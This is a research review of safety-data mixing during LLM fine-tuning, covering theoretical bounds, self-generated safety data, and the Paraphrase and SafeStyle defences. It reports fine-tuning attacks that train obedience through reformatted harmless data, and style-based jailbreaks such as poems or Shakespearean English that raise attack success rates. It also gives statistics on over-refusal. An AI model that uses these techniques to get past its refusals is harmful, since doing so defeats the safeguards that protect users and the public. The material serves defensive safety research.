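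$$G_f(\theta) \le \lambda \sum_{x \in \hat D \cap D_f} \hat D(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu_f(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that can occur in both the safety data and the task data, which Chen and colleagues call context overlap. Suppose the tutoring company's quiz data include a question about how pharmacists spot forged prescriptions, with an answer, and the safety data include the same question with a refusal. The two datasets then train the model to respond in opposite ways. If such questions make up 2% of the safety data, the responses differ by 30 nats, and $\lambda$ is 0.11, the limit on the task's extra loss is about 0.07 nats. If both datasets answer the question in the same way, the overlap adds nothing to this limit.

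To prove this, Chen and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with a hybrid that gives the task response to every task prompt and the safety response to every other prompt. The hybrid fits the task perfectly and loses accuracy on the safety data only for prompts that also appear in the task data. The best-fitting model's combined loss is no higher than the hybrid's, which limits how much task performance it can lose.

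The hybrid has to be a model that training could produce. Chen and colleagues assume that the model class can reproduce each dataset's responses, but this doesn't mean that one model can reproduce both, as the filter with a single cut-off shows. The assumption that one model can reproduce both is more plausible for a large language model, and it resembles the domain adaptation assumption that the joint error is zero.

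Exact prompt overlap is also a poor measure of conflict, because identical prompts rarely recur. As a result, Theorem 2 would usually predict almost no penalty for mixing in safety data, even when nearly identical prompts call for opposite responses.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show how such prompts can interfere. They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, weighted at 20%, and harmless examples, weighted at 80%. Then they removed the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The model refused 71% of these harmless prompts, up from 4% before training. When the researchers reworded the prompts to be much less similar to the originals, the rate fell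 to 45%.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes that the model trains on the task prompts themselves. In another test, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 examples from Alpaca with 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones. The model then refused 1% of maths problems instead of 96%, although the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1% to 8%. So a model can learn to separate similar prompts that need different responses, but it may need examples of both kinds.

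### How informative are the limits?

The proof of Theorem 1 needs a stronger assumption than the one Chen and colleagues state. They assume that $\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \le C$, which holds for every model with $C=0$ because no probability exceeds 1. The proof requires the absolute value of the logarithm to be at most $C$, so every response must have a probability of at least $e^{-C}$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{100}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. At least one has a probability of $1/32{,}000^{100}$ or less, so $C$ must be at least 1,037.

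For a typical mix, the bound is uninformative whatever the value of $C$. The safety gap cannot exceed $C$, because no loss does. The penalty term alone is at least $C$ unless $\lambda$ is above 2, which requires more than two-thirds of the training examples to be safety data. At a 10% mix, the penalty is $18C$. A more careful proof halves the constant, since losses cannot be negative, but the penalty is still $9C$. The bound is also uninformative once the total variation between the prompt distributions exceeds one quarter, and the total variation between plain questions and quiz items is close to 1.

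The theorem contains no term for sample size. It treats the substitute data as a complete distribution, so the limit is the same for 100 safety examples as for 10,000.

Like the domain adaptation bound, Theorem 1 limits only an average. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that the average loss can stay low while the loss on a fixed share of prompts rises much more. For example, the average loss could rise by 0.1 nats while the right response to 1% of prompts became more than 8,000 times less probable. They propose limiting the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a chosen amount.

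Theorem 1 also doesn't account for where training starts, which matters in a short fine-tuning run. In a separate theorem, Chen and colleagues show that if the parameters stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the starting model, and the loss on the original safety data changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the safety gap grows by at most $K\epsilon$. Limiting this distance requires no safety data, but in their experiments it restricted task learning more than mixing in safety data did. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) also limits movement away from the starting model, but in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It proves that safety doesn't decline if the reward is statistically independent of safety.

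### Tests on ordinary instruction data

Chen and colleagues tested their theorems on Llama 2 7B, but used no safety data. They first trained the base model on Orca, a general collection of instructions with GPT-4 responses, and treated Orca as the original alignment data. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks, using different instruction datasets as the substitute alignment data, and measured the loss on 20,000 Orca examples.

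The most useful comparison is between two versions of Alpaca with the same prompts. One has responses from GPT-4, as Orca does, and the other has responses from an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 version preserved more of the Orca training at every penalty strength tested. Since the prompts were identical, this supports the prediction that a mismatch in responses matters. Using Orca itself as the substitute preserved even more of the training.

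The evidence on overlap is weaker. The capability gap was smallest for code editing and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to context overlap, but they compared broad subject matter rather than counting shared prompts. Code also differs from general text in many other ways.

They also state that more overlap between alignment data and task data makes a fine-tuned model less safe. Neither theorem shows this, because Theorem 2 concerns task performance and the limit in Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the task data.

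None of the experiments measured harmful answers. A model could move away from Orca's wording, which would widen the gap, without becoming any more likely to help with forgery.

### Safety data that the model generates

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tested substitute data on real safety benchmarks. Each model generated its own substitute, because earlier evidence suggested that this can recover something close to the original data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily reproduce material from their later training stages.

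The method starts by telling the model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft, and asking it to repeat the request. The researchers write the first words of the reply, so the model continues with a request. They collected 512 candidates for each of 38 topics, removed near-duplicates and irrelevant prompts, and had the model answer the rest. The WildGuard classifier then flagged unsafe responses, and the model wrote refusals to replace them.

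If $C_s$ is the joint distribution of original prompts and responses and $\hat C$ that of the generated ones, the divergence between them has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(C_s\,\|\,\hat C) = \mathrm{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The first part is the query shift, which measures how much the generated prompts differ from the original ones. The second is the response mismatch. It should be small if the original training worked, because that training taught the model to reproduce $\mu_s$.

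Fang and colleagues argue that both parts are small, but their evidence shows only that the generated data are closer to the original data than the alternatives are. They tested this on OLMo 2, the only model in their study with public training data. On MAUVE, which measures the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, the generated prompts scored 0.455 against the originals and the generated responses scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for prompts and 0.244 for responses. A score of 0.455 is hard to describe as a minimal shift, and MAUVE doesn't estimate the KL divergence in the formula.

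In the main experiment, safety data made up 10% of the training examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five tasks and measured the harmful score, the share of harmful test prompts that led to an unsafe response. The public alternatives were Aegis and BeaverTails. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second, a collection of harmful prompts and labelled responses. The table gives average harmful scores in per cent.

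| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | Not public | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | Not public | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | Not public | 13.68 |

Generated data did about as well as the original data on OLMo 2. The difference between 0.50% and 0.60% is too small to show that the generated data did better, since results with the original data varied by about 0.1 points between runs. The comparison favored the original data, because two of the three original safety datasets come from the same sources as some of the test prompts. But OLMo 2 was already so safe that there was little harm to prevent.

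### Matching or correcting?

Llama 3's harmful score fell from 3.73% before fine-tuning to 0.58% afterward. Preserving the original training can't explain this improvement. Fang and colleagues also tested the stages of their method separately, which helps identify the cause.

| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Generated data, unprocessed | 0.55% | 5.91% |
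| Filtered, with unsafe responses removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Filtered, with unsafe responses replaced by refusals | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For OLMo 2, unprocessed data were enough. That result is the study's best evidence for matching, because nobody had corrected the responses. Unprocessed data made almost no difference for Llama 3, and nearly all of its improvement came from replacing unsafe responses with refusals. Those refusals may be closer to Llama 3's original safety data than its own unsafe answers were, but outside researchers can't check this because that safety data is not public.

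The replacement also changed which prompts the training data included. Up to half of the safety examples in the final mix had prompts that the model had answered unsafely, whereas removing unsafe responses left none of these prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) found a similar gap when Qwen3 8B generated refusals to harmful political requests, where a single attempt failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 20% of the prompts. Discarding such failures removes the prompts on which a model most needs training.

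Filling the gap can cause over-refusal. After retrying the failed prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues had refusals for all but 0.2%. Training only on these refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9% to 85%, but it also raised the rate for a set of harmless prompts from 2% to 74%. Fang and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results would not directly show over-refusal. One of the Llama 3 responses they treat as unsafe agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many developers would want the model to do.

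Another difficulty is that WildGuard both selected the responses to replace and scored the final models. A model that learned to match WildGuard's classifications would score well even where those classifications were wrong. A second classifier gave broadly similar results, but only for the models before fine-tuning.

### When the responses don't match

Using BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data, even though Fang and colleagues kept only responses labeled "safe". The prompts probably don't explain this, because by MAUVE they were almost as close to OLMo 2's original prompts as the prompts in Aegis, which did far less damage.

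The responses are a more likely cause. Ji and colleagues generated them with Alpaca 7B, an early model with weak safety training, at a setting that encourages varied wording. Annotators labelled a response safe if they judged that the exchange carried no risk in any of 14 categories, so a safe response need not be a refusal. In the larger release of the dataset, they agreed on this label about 82% of the time, so some harmful responses are probably labelled safe. Llama 3 may therefore have learned to answer harmful prompts in Alpaca's style without learning to avoid harmful answers.

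Entesari and Fazlyab's results support this explanation. They trained three models on 5,000 safe-labelled BeaverTails examples, with no task data, and tested them on other prompts from the same dataset, so the training and test prompts matched closely. The harmful score still rose from 55% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43% to 55% for Qwen 3.5 9B. It fell from 43% to 35% for Qwen 3.5 4B, so the damage depends on the model. These scores are much higher than those in Fang and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies use different judges and thresholds for harm.

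MAUVE scores for responses do not reliably predict harm either. BeaverTails responses scored as more similar to OLMo 2's original responses than Aegis responses did (0.265 versus 0.219), yet mixing in BeaverTails produced over five times as many harmful answers as mixing in Aegis. Two responses can be similar in subject and style even when only one gives dangerous help.

Theorem 1 doesn't predict the damage. For any substitute dataset, its bound falls as $\lambda$ rises, because the mismatch terms stay the same and the penalty term shrinks. The bound therefore implies that adding BeaverTails would always be better than adding nothing. A useful bound would need a mismatch penalty that grows with the weight on the safety data.

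Matching the source of the responses may also reduce over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues compared harmless examples with responses from another model to harmless examples with responses from Qwen3 8B itself. Using the model's own responses cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2% but modestly increased harmful answers. The two datasets were not perfectly matched in other respects, so the source of the responses may not account for the whole difference.

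A response the model wrote itself can still be a poor training target. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals with responses that explained why each request was harmful. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 24% of test prompts after safety training on fixed refusals, and to 11% after training on explanations. Further training on ordinary data raised these figures to 87% and 70%. The effect of the explanations lasted somewhat better, but the model lost most of its safety either way. The refusals in GR-SAP worked well while they remained in the training mix, but Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would survive another round of fine-tuning without them.

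### More safety data can do worse

Theorem 1 is also misleading about how much safety data to add. Raising the share from 10% to 30% increases $\lambda$ from 0.11 to 0.43 and cuts the penalty term by almost three-quarters, but Fang and colleagues usually saw harmful answers increase. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on maths problems from GSM8K, its harmful score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86% to 8.07%, still well below the score of about 23% without safety data.

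The increase doesn't refute the theorem, which gives only an upper limit. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. There may also have been too few corrected responses. A 30% mix for GSM8K needs about 2,150 safety examples, half of which should be corrected responses. Unsafe responses usually make up less than 10% of the generated data, which came from at most 19,456 prompts per model before filtering. If there weren't enough corrected responses to make up half the safety examples, the larger mix would have contained a smaller proportion of the refusals that helped Llama 3 most.

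## Does rewriting safety data in the style of the fine-tuning data work?

Rewriting safety data has worked very well in some experiments and made almost no difference in others. It helps most when fine-tuning has taught a model to comply with requests in a certain style and the rewritten safety examples use that style. When the fine-tuning data are ordinary and varied, unmodified safety data do nearly as well. Some of the benefit may come from better refusals, since the model used to rewrite the requests can also change the responses.

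### How Paraphrase works

Eiras and colleagues presented their rewriting method, Paraphrase, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. They designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A malicious customer can reformat harmless task data to train the model to be obedient, and the reformatted data is hard to detect. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any reformatted dataset.

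To apply Paraphrase, the company gives another language model four examples from the customer's data and one safety example. It instructs the model to rewrite the safety example in the format and style of the customer's examples while keeping the content of the original response. The company then mixes the rewritten examples into the customer's data. The rewriting model was GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B. The safety examples came from an earlier study by Bianchi and colleagues. They pair harmful instructions with refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote.

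Eiras and colleagues compared Paraphrase with mixing in unmodified safety examples and with mixing in only the 100 longest. In most of their experiments they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven task datasets, and tested the defences on three of these. They also ran a smaller test with GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. Their description suggests that the harmful test requests used the same format as the fine-tuning data.

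### Tests against obedience training

In the GPT-3.5 test, safety data made up 10% of the mix. The table gives the attack success rate for the ordinary PIQA format and three adversarial ones.

| Format of the customer's data | No safety data | Unmodified safety data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedience framing | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0% |
| Questions turned into instructions | 29.42% | 0% | 0% |
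| Both changes | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0% |

The zero in the third row may not show that unmodified safety data were enough, because that model answered only 20.89% of PIQA questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. It may often have failed to give a recognisable answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent responses make safety judgements unreliable, and this model could be a similar case. With Paraphrase, accuracy in the same format was 68.85%.

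For Llama 2, safety data made up half of the mix. With both adversarial changes to PIQA, the attack success rate was 79.8% without safety data, 77.1% with unmodified examples, 72.9% with the longest examples and 0.2% with Paraphrase. Unmodified examples reduced the rate from 51.9% to 5.6% on the multiple-choice dataset MMLU, but raised it from 8.3% to 25.2% on PIQA with the obedience framing. Paraphrase also reduced the rate from 7.5% to zero on a dataset that used all three adversarial formats in equal parts.

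Paraphrase had no such advantage when the task data were in their ordinary format. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 19% of a second test set of harmful questions before fine-tuning, 0–3% after training with unmodified safety data, and 9–19% after training with rewritten data. Ordinary fine-tuning had not created a new weakness for the rewritten examples to correct, and the unmodified examples may have been better at teaching the model to refuse.

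In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute that ordinary task data are this harmless. They fine-tuned newer models at ten times the learning rate Eiras and colleagues used, and Llama 3 8B answered 31% of harmful requests after training on the maths problems in GSM8K. The higher rate usually improved task accuracy, so honest customers have a reason to choose it.

### How much rewritten data, and at what cost?

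In most of the formats that Eiras and colleagues tried on PIQA, a mix with only 1% rewritten safety examples kept Llama 2's attack success rate below 5%. In the most damaging format, the other methods left it at 40% or higher even when safety data made up half of the mix.

The same percentage can mean very different numbers of examples. PIQA has about 16,000 training examples, so 1% is roughly 160. But for the two formats that turned questions into instructions, the researchers normally fine-tuned on only 1% of each dataset. If they did so here, a 1% mix contained one or two rewritten examples.

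Rewritten data also made over-refusal more common. On 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo, models trained with Paraphrase typically refused more often than models trained with the other defences. The Paraphrase models still refused less often than the original Llama 2, which refused 78% of these prompts.

The wording of the refusals could have contributed to this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety responses that only refused with responses that only gave a reason. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 48% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on 256 bare refusals, and with 16% after 2,048. When trained on reasons alone, it complied with about 70% regardless of the number of examples. A rewriting model that shortens or standardises refusals could therefore increase over-refusal even if the new format has no effect.

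### Do harmful requests succeed more often in some styles?

Paraphrase is a defense against deliberate attacks, but an innocent customer may also fine-tune a model to write only poems or legal documents. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) studied how this kind of training affects refusals.

They began with 36 chat models and 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets. GPT-4o reduced each request to its harmful core by removing phrases such as "create a list of". For 32 of the 36 models, the attack success rate was higher with the full request than with the core alone. The difference was largest for Mistral's models and small or negative for Gemma and Llama models. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the difference.

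This comparison changes more than style, because "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" is a request and "chemical warfare agents" is only a topic. A model might give less harmful detail when shown only the topic, for reasons unrelated to lists. In a more controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful cores. Asking for a list raised the average attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10 for a poem and 29 for Shakespearean English. Style still matters in frontier models. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), rewriting harmful requests in humanities styles raised attack success from 3.84% to 55.14%.

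To see whether fine-tuning causes the weakness, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of a dataset, each with 1,000 harmless instructions. One version asked for lists, another asked for poems, and another kept the original variety of styles. They then tested each model on the same harmful requests in every style. Fine-tuning increased harmful answers in every case, but the increase was much larger when the training and test styles matched. Training on lists also considerably increased harmful answers in other styles, while training on varied styles caused the smallest increase overall.

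Further tests separated the effect of a style's meaning from the effect of its wording. After training on "Create a list to", the model also became more likely to answer harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was much smaller when a request shared the opening words but did not ask for the same style. This suggests that rewritten safety examples have to ask for the same kind of output, and that copying a few words may not be enough.

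### Fifty safety examples in the right style

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, a defence that adds 50 safety examples in the style of the fine-tuning data. For a dataset of poems, each harmful instruction begins with "Write a poem to". For a dataset with many styles, GPT-4o identifies the style phrases, and the developer samples ten common word pairs from them. GPT-4o then includes one or more of these pairs in each safety example.

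The researchers chose 50 examples after adding different amounts of list-style safety data to 10,000 list instructions. Adding more reduced harmful answers further but made the model's ordinary list-style responses worse. They also tried 50 safety examples in each of several other styles. When the task data were lists, unmodified examples and examples with the style removed both helped. Only examples in the matching style fully preserved safety for lists and for poems.

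The main experiment used 10,000 harmless instructions in each of six styles. The table gives the change in Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on harmful requests in the same style, so +0.394 means a rise of 39.4 percentage points.

| Style | No safety data | Unmodified safety data | Paraphrase | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +0.280 | −0.032 | −0.022 | −0.036 |
| Poem | +0.394 | +0.166 | +0.224 | −0.015 |
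| News story | +0.342 | +0.045 | +0.073 | −0.082 |
| Legal document | +0.567 | +0.096 | +0.086 | −0.086 |
| Shakespearean English | +0.132 | −0.069 | −0.049 | −0.340 |
| Code | +0.360 | −0.017 | −0.024 | −0.084 |

SafeStyle was the safest method in every row, and results were similar with two other judge models. For Shakespearean English, it made the model safer than the original, which often answered harmful requests in that style. This suggests that the original safety training had rarely covered the style and that the matched examples helped to make up for it.

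Unmodified safety data came much closer to matching SafeStyle on two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, which contain many styles. Without safety data, training on Dolly raised Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate by 42 points. With unmodified safety data the rate fell by 3.7 points, and with SafeStyle it fell by 4.5. Across the three models tested on these datasets, SafeStyle's advantage over unmodified data ranged from less than 1 point to about 6. The test requests in these experiments kept their original wording, so no single style linked them to the training data.

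A model can also keep its refusals without any safety data. Another defence in the comparison limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few words of a response. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on poems, this defence held the rise to 0.006, though the model improved less at writing in the new style.

### Why the matching style should matter

A small model shows why safety data without poems may only partly protect a model trained on poems. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be 1 if the request asks for a poem, and suppose that

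$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(a + b\,h + c\,s), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With $a=-4$, $b=6$ and $c=0$, the model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, whether or not they ask for a poem. Suppose training on harmless poems lowers $c$ to $-3$, because the model always complied with requests for poems in that data. It still refuses 88% of plain harmful requests, but only 27% of harmful requests for poems.

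Unmodified safety data can't change $c$, because $s$ is 0 in every example, but they can still help by raising $b$. If $b$ rises to 7, the model refuses 95% of plain harmful requests and 50% of harmful requests for poems. By then the model makes few errors on the safety data, so more examples of the same kind would add little.

Matched examples act on the poem style directly, and each one also has a larger effect than a plain example. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the size of the update is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong response. Just after training on poems, that probability is 73% for a harmful request for a poem and 12% for a plain harmful request, so a matched example initially has about six times the effect.

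In domain adaptation terms, unmodified safety data fail to cover the harmful requests on which fine-tuning has weakened safety the most. To cover them, safety data must share the features that the task data taught the model to associate with compliance. Other similarities, such as average length, should matter much less. This would also explain why Paraphrase had no advantage on ordinary task data, which had not made Llama 2 more compliant with harmful requests.

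### Why did Paraphrase succeed in one study and not the other?

Paraphrase did far better than unmodified safety data in tests by Eiras and colleagues. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the two differed by less than 3 percentage points for nearly every combination of model and style. The main exception was poems, where Paraphrase did worse than unmodified data for Llama 3.1 8B and better for Gemma 3 12B.

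| | Eiras and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning data | Adversarial formats train obedience | Harmless data train a single style |
| Rewriting model | GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B | Not stated |
| Safety examples | 1% to 50% of the mix | 50 per 10,000 task examples |
| Fine-tuning | LoRA, one pass through the data | All parameters, two passes |

Both studies started with the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, so the original data can't explain the conflict. The small number of examples can't explain it alone either, because SafeStyle succeeded with the same 50. Paraphrase might still need more examples than SafeStyle if only some of its rewrites are useful.

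Another possibility is that unmodified data already worked so well in the second study that Paraphrase had little left to improve. That fits the results for lists and code but not those for legal documents. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on legal documents, its attack success rate rose by 0.705 without safety data, 0.445 with unmodified data and 0.436 with Paraphrase. With SafeStyle, it fell by 0.064, so Paraphrase had plenty of room to do better.

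The most likely explanation is that the rewritten examples in the second study didn't consistently include a request for the right style. SafeStyle guarantees this request, at least for datasets with a single style, while Paraphrase relies on the rewriting model, which might copy the tone of the task data but leave out the request for a poem. Still, a capable model given four instructions beginning with "Write a poem to" ought to reproduce the pattern. Xiao and colleagues describe their version of Paraphrase only as modifying safety data to mimic the fine-tuning data. Counting how many of its rewritten examples included a request for a poem would help test this explanation.

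### Are the rewritten refusals simply better?

Zhang and colleagues independently tested Paraphrase on newer models. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, translation and code, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. For Paraphrase, they used Llama 2 13B to rewrite the safety data. They also tested self-distillation, in which the model being trained rewrites the safety responses itself, and their own method, DataRx, which selects the safety examples whose refusals differ most from the model's current responses, without rewriting them. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the tasks.

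| Model | Safety dataset | No safety data | Unmodified | Paraphrase | Self-distillation | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 20.2 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 19.1 | 50.1 | 17.7 | 35.4 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 78.8 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 82.2 | 62.4 |
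| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 39.9 | 30.0 |

Paraphrase improved on unmodified data in all six rows. The gain was 16 to 39 points with BeaverTails, whose responses are unreliable, and only 1 to 8 points with Aegis. If the main cause were a better match in format, it would not be obvious why the gain depends so much on the quality of the original responses. Llama 2 13B has had safety training, so it may have replaced some of the poor BeaverTails responses with clear refusals. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that correcting the unsafe responses in their generated safety data made models safer than dropping those examples did.

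Self-distillation gives further evidence for this explanation. It doesn't copy the format of the task, yet for Llama 3 it undid nearly all the damage from BeaverTails. But it was much less effective for Qwen, so better responses may not fully explain the results. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related kind of matching for another purpose. It rewrites safety data to resemble the model's own output and finds that this helps preserve reasoning ability.

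The test requests came from three public benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention reformatting them to match the tasks. If the requests were in their original form, Paraphrase cannot have helped by matching them, because it made the safety data less like plain requests. Its effect also varied by task. With Aegis, Paraphrase cut Qwen's attack success rate from 27.1% to 12.8% after training on medical questions, but after training on code the rate was 18.6% with Paraphrase and 3.2% with unmodified data.

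### Matching the subject as well as the style

A study of newer models supports matching safety data to deployment inputs without any rewriting of style. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on 1,000 examples of appropriate advice, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others can reproduce the work. The models then gave similar advice where it was harmful, for instance about app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%.

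Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the rate of misaligned answers, but adding 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions brought it back to about its original level. Shared wording explained only part of the effect. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the test questions to be as different as possible from the originals, the models gave fewer misaligned answers but still far more than before fine-tuning.

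The 50 examples matched the test questions unusually closely because both came from the same generated collection. A developer would first have to discover that advice about research data could affect answers about privacy. Rewriting general safety examples in the style of the research questions might not help, since few of those examples would be about privacy.

### Controls that could isolate the effect of style

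An experiment could rule out better refusals as the explanation by using the same refusal in every safety example and varying only the request. Zhang and colleagues did this to study a different question, pairing a fixed refusal with harmful requests that the model already refused and with others that it answered. Training on the answered requests made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. Matched examples might therefore help partly because they contain requests that the model would otherwise answer. Comparing matched requests with plain ones that the model answers just as often would show whether style has an effect of its own.

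Tests of rewriting should also include a control in which the same model rewrites the safety data in the style of an unrelated task. This would change the examples just as much without matching them to the fine-tuning data. Xiao and colleagues come close to this by comparing safety examples in several styles, but they cover only Llama 3.1 8B and two styles of task data.

Matching safety data to one style didn't seem to weaken refusals in other styles. After training on legal documents without safety data, Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate rose by an average of 56 points across six styles. With unmodified safety data, the average was 0.9 points below its original level, and with SafeStyle it was 1.5 points below.

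Harmless requests in the matched style need testing too, because a model could learn to refuse the style itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this effect in an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on harmful prompts framed as jailbreaks, the model refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts with similar framing. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in that framing cut refusals to between 30% and 51% but raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 points. With Paraphrase and SafeStyle, the task data already include thousands of harmless examples in the right style, but few probably sound dangerous.

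The newest model in these tests of Paraphrase and SafeStyle is Gemma 3 12B, which Google released in March 2025. None of the tests includes a current frontier model.

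## Why can similarity to the fine-tuning data weaken safety?

Safety examples that resemble the fine-tuning data can leave a model less safe if it trains on them only before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then teaches it to comply with inputs much like the ones it had learned to refuse. Matched safety data avoid this problem because the model trains on them alongside the task data. The evidence that similarity weakens safety is fairly consistent, but most of the effects are small and their cause is unclear.

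### Choosing safety data before fine-tuning

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained their own chat models so they could control the safety data. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The official chat version of Llama 2 generated the responses to the harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on one of four datasets: Alpaca, SAMSum (conversations with summaries), 100 harmless requests for lists, or 100 harmful questions with harmful answers.

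For each dataset, they chose 1,000 or 5,000 of the 7,774 available safety examples. They took the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. To measure similarity, they ran every example through a chat model without safety training and recorded its internal representation, $f$, at the last token of the response. The score of a safety example $z$ is its average cosine similarity to the task examples $t_1,\ldots,t_m$:

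$$s(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f(z), f(t_j)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because of the averaging, a high score means an example lies close to the overall direction of the task data. High-scoring examples therefore tend to resemble each other. If two examples each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same direction, they must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other.

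The table shows some of the harmful scores, in per cent, for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning. With safety mixing, the researchers added the same general safety examples for every model, amounting to 3% of the Alpaca data.

| Fine-tuning data | Earlier safety examples | Safety mixing | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | Yes | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 |
| Alpaca | 5,000 | No | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
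| Alpaca | 1,000 | No | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
| Harmful answers | 5,000 | No | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |

The top row shows one of the largest differences in the study. Random selection did worst in the third row, and the least similar examples did worst in the last row.

### How strong is the pattern?

Hsiung and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the most and least similar safety data for Llama 2 7B, some with a second defence, and the least similar data gave a lower harmful score in 23. The average difference was only about 4 percentage points, or 12 of what appear to be 300 test requests, and the comparisons came from just eight pairs of starting models. Small differences like these need caution because Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can cause surprising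 variation in safety results.

The least similar data also led to lower harmful scores in all 24 comparisons on three other models. However, the models trained on that data were already safer before fine-tuning. The table shows how many points higher the harmful score was with the most similar data, averaged over the four datasets and without any added defence.

| Model | Safety examples | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
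|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
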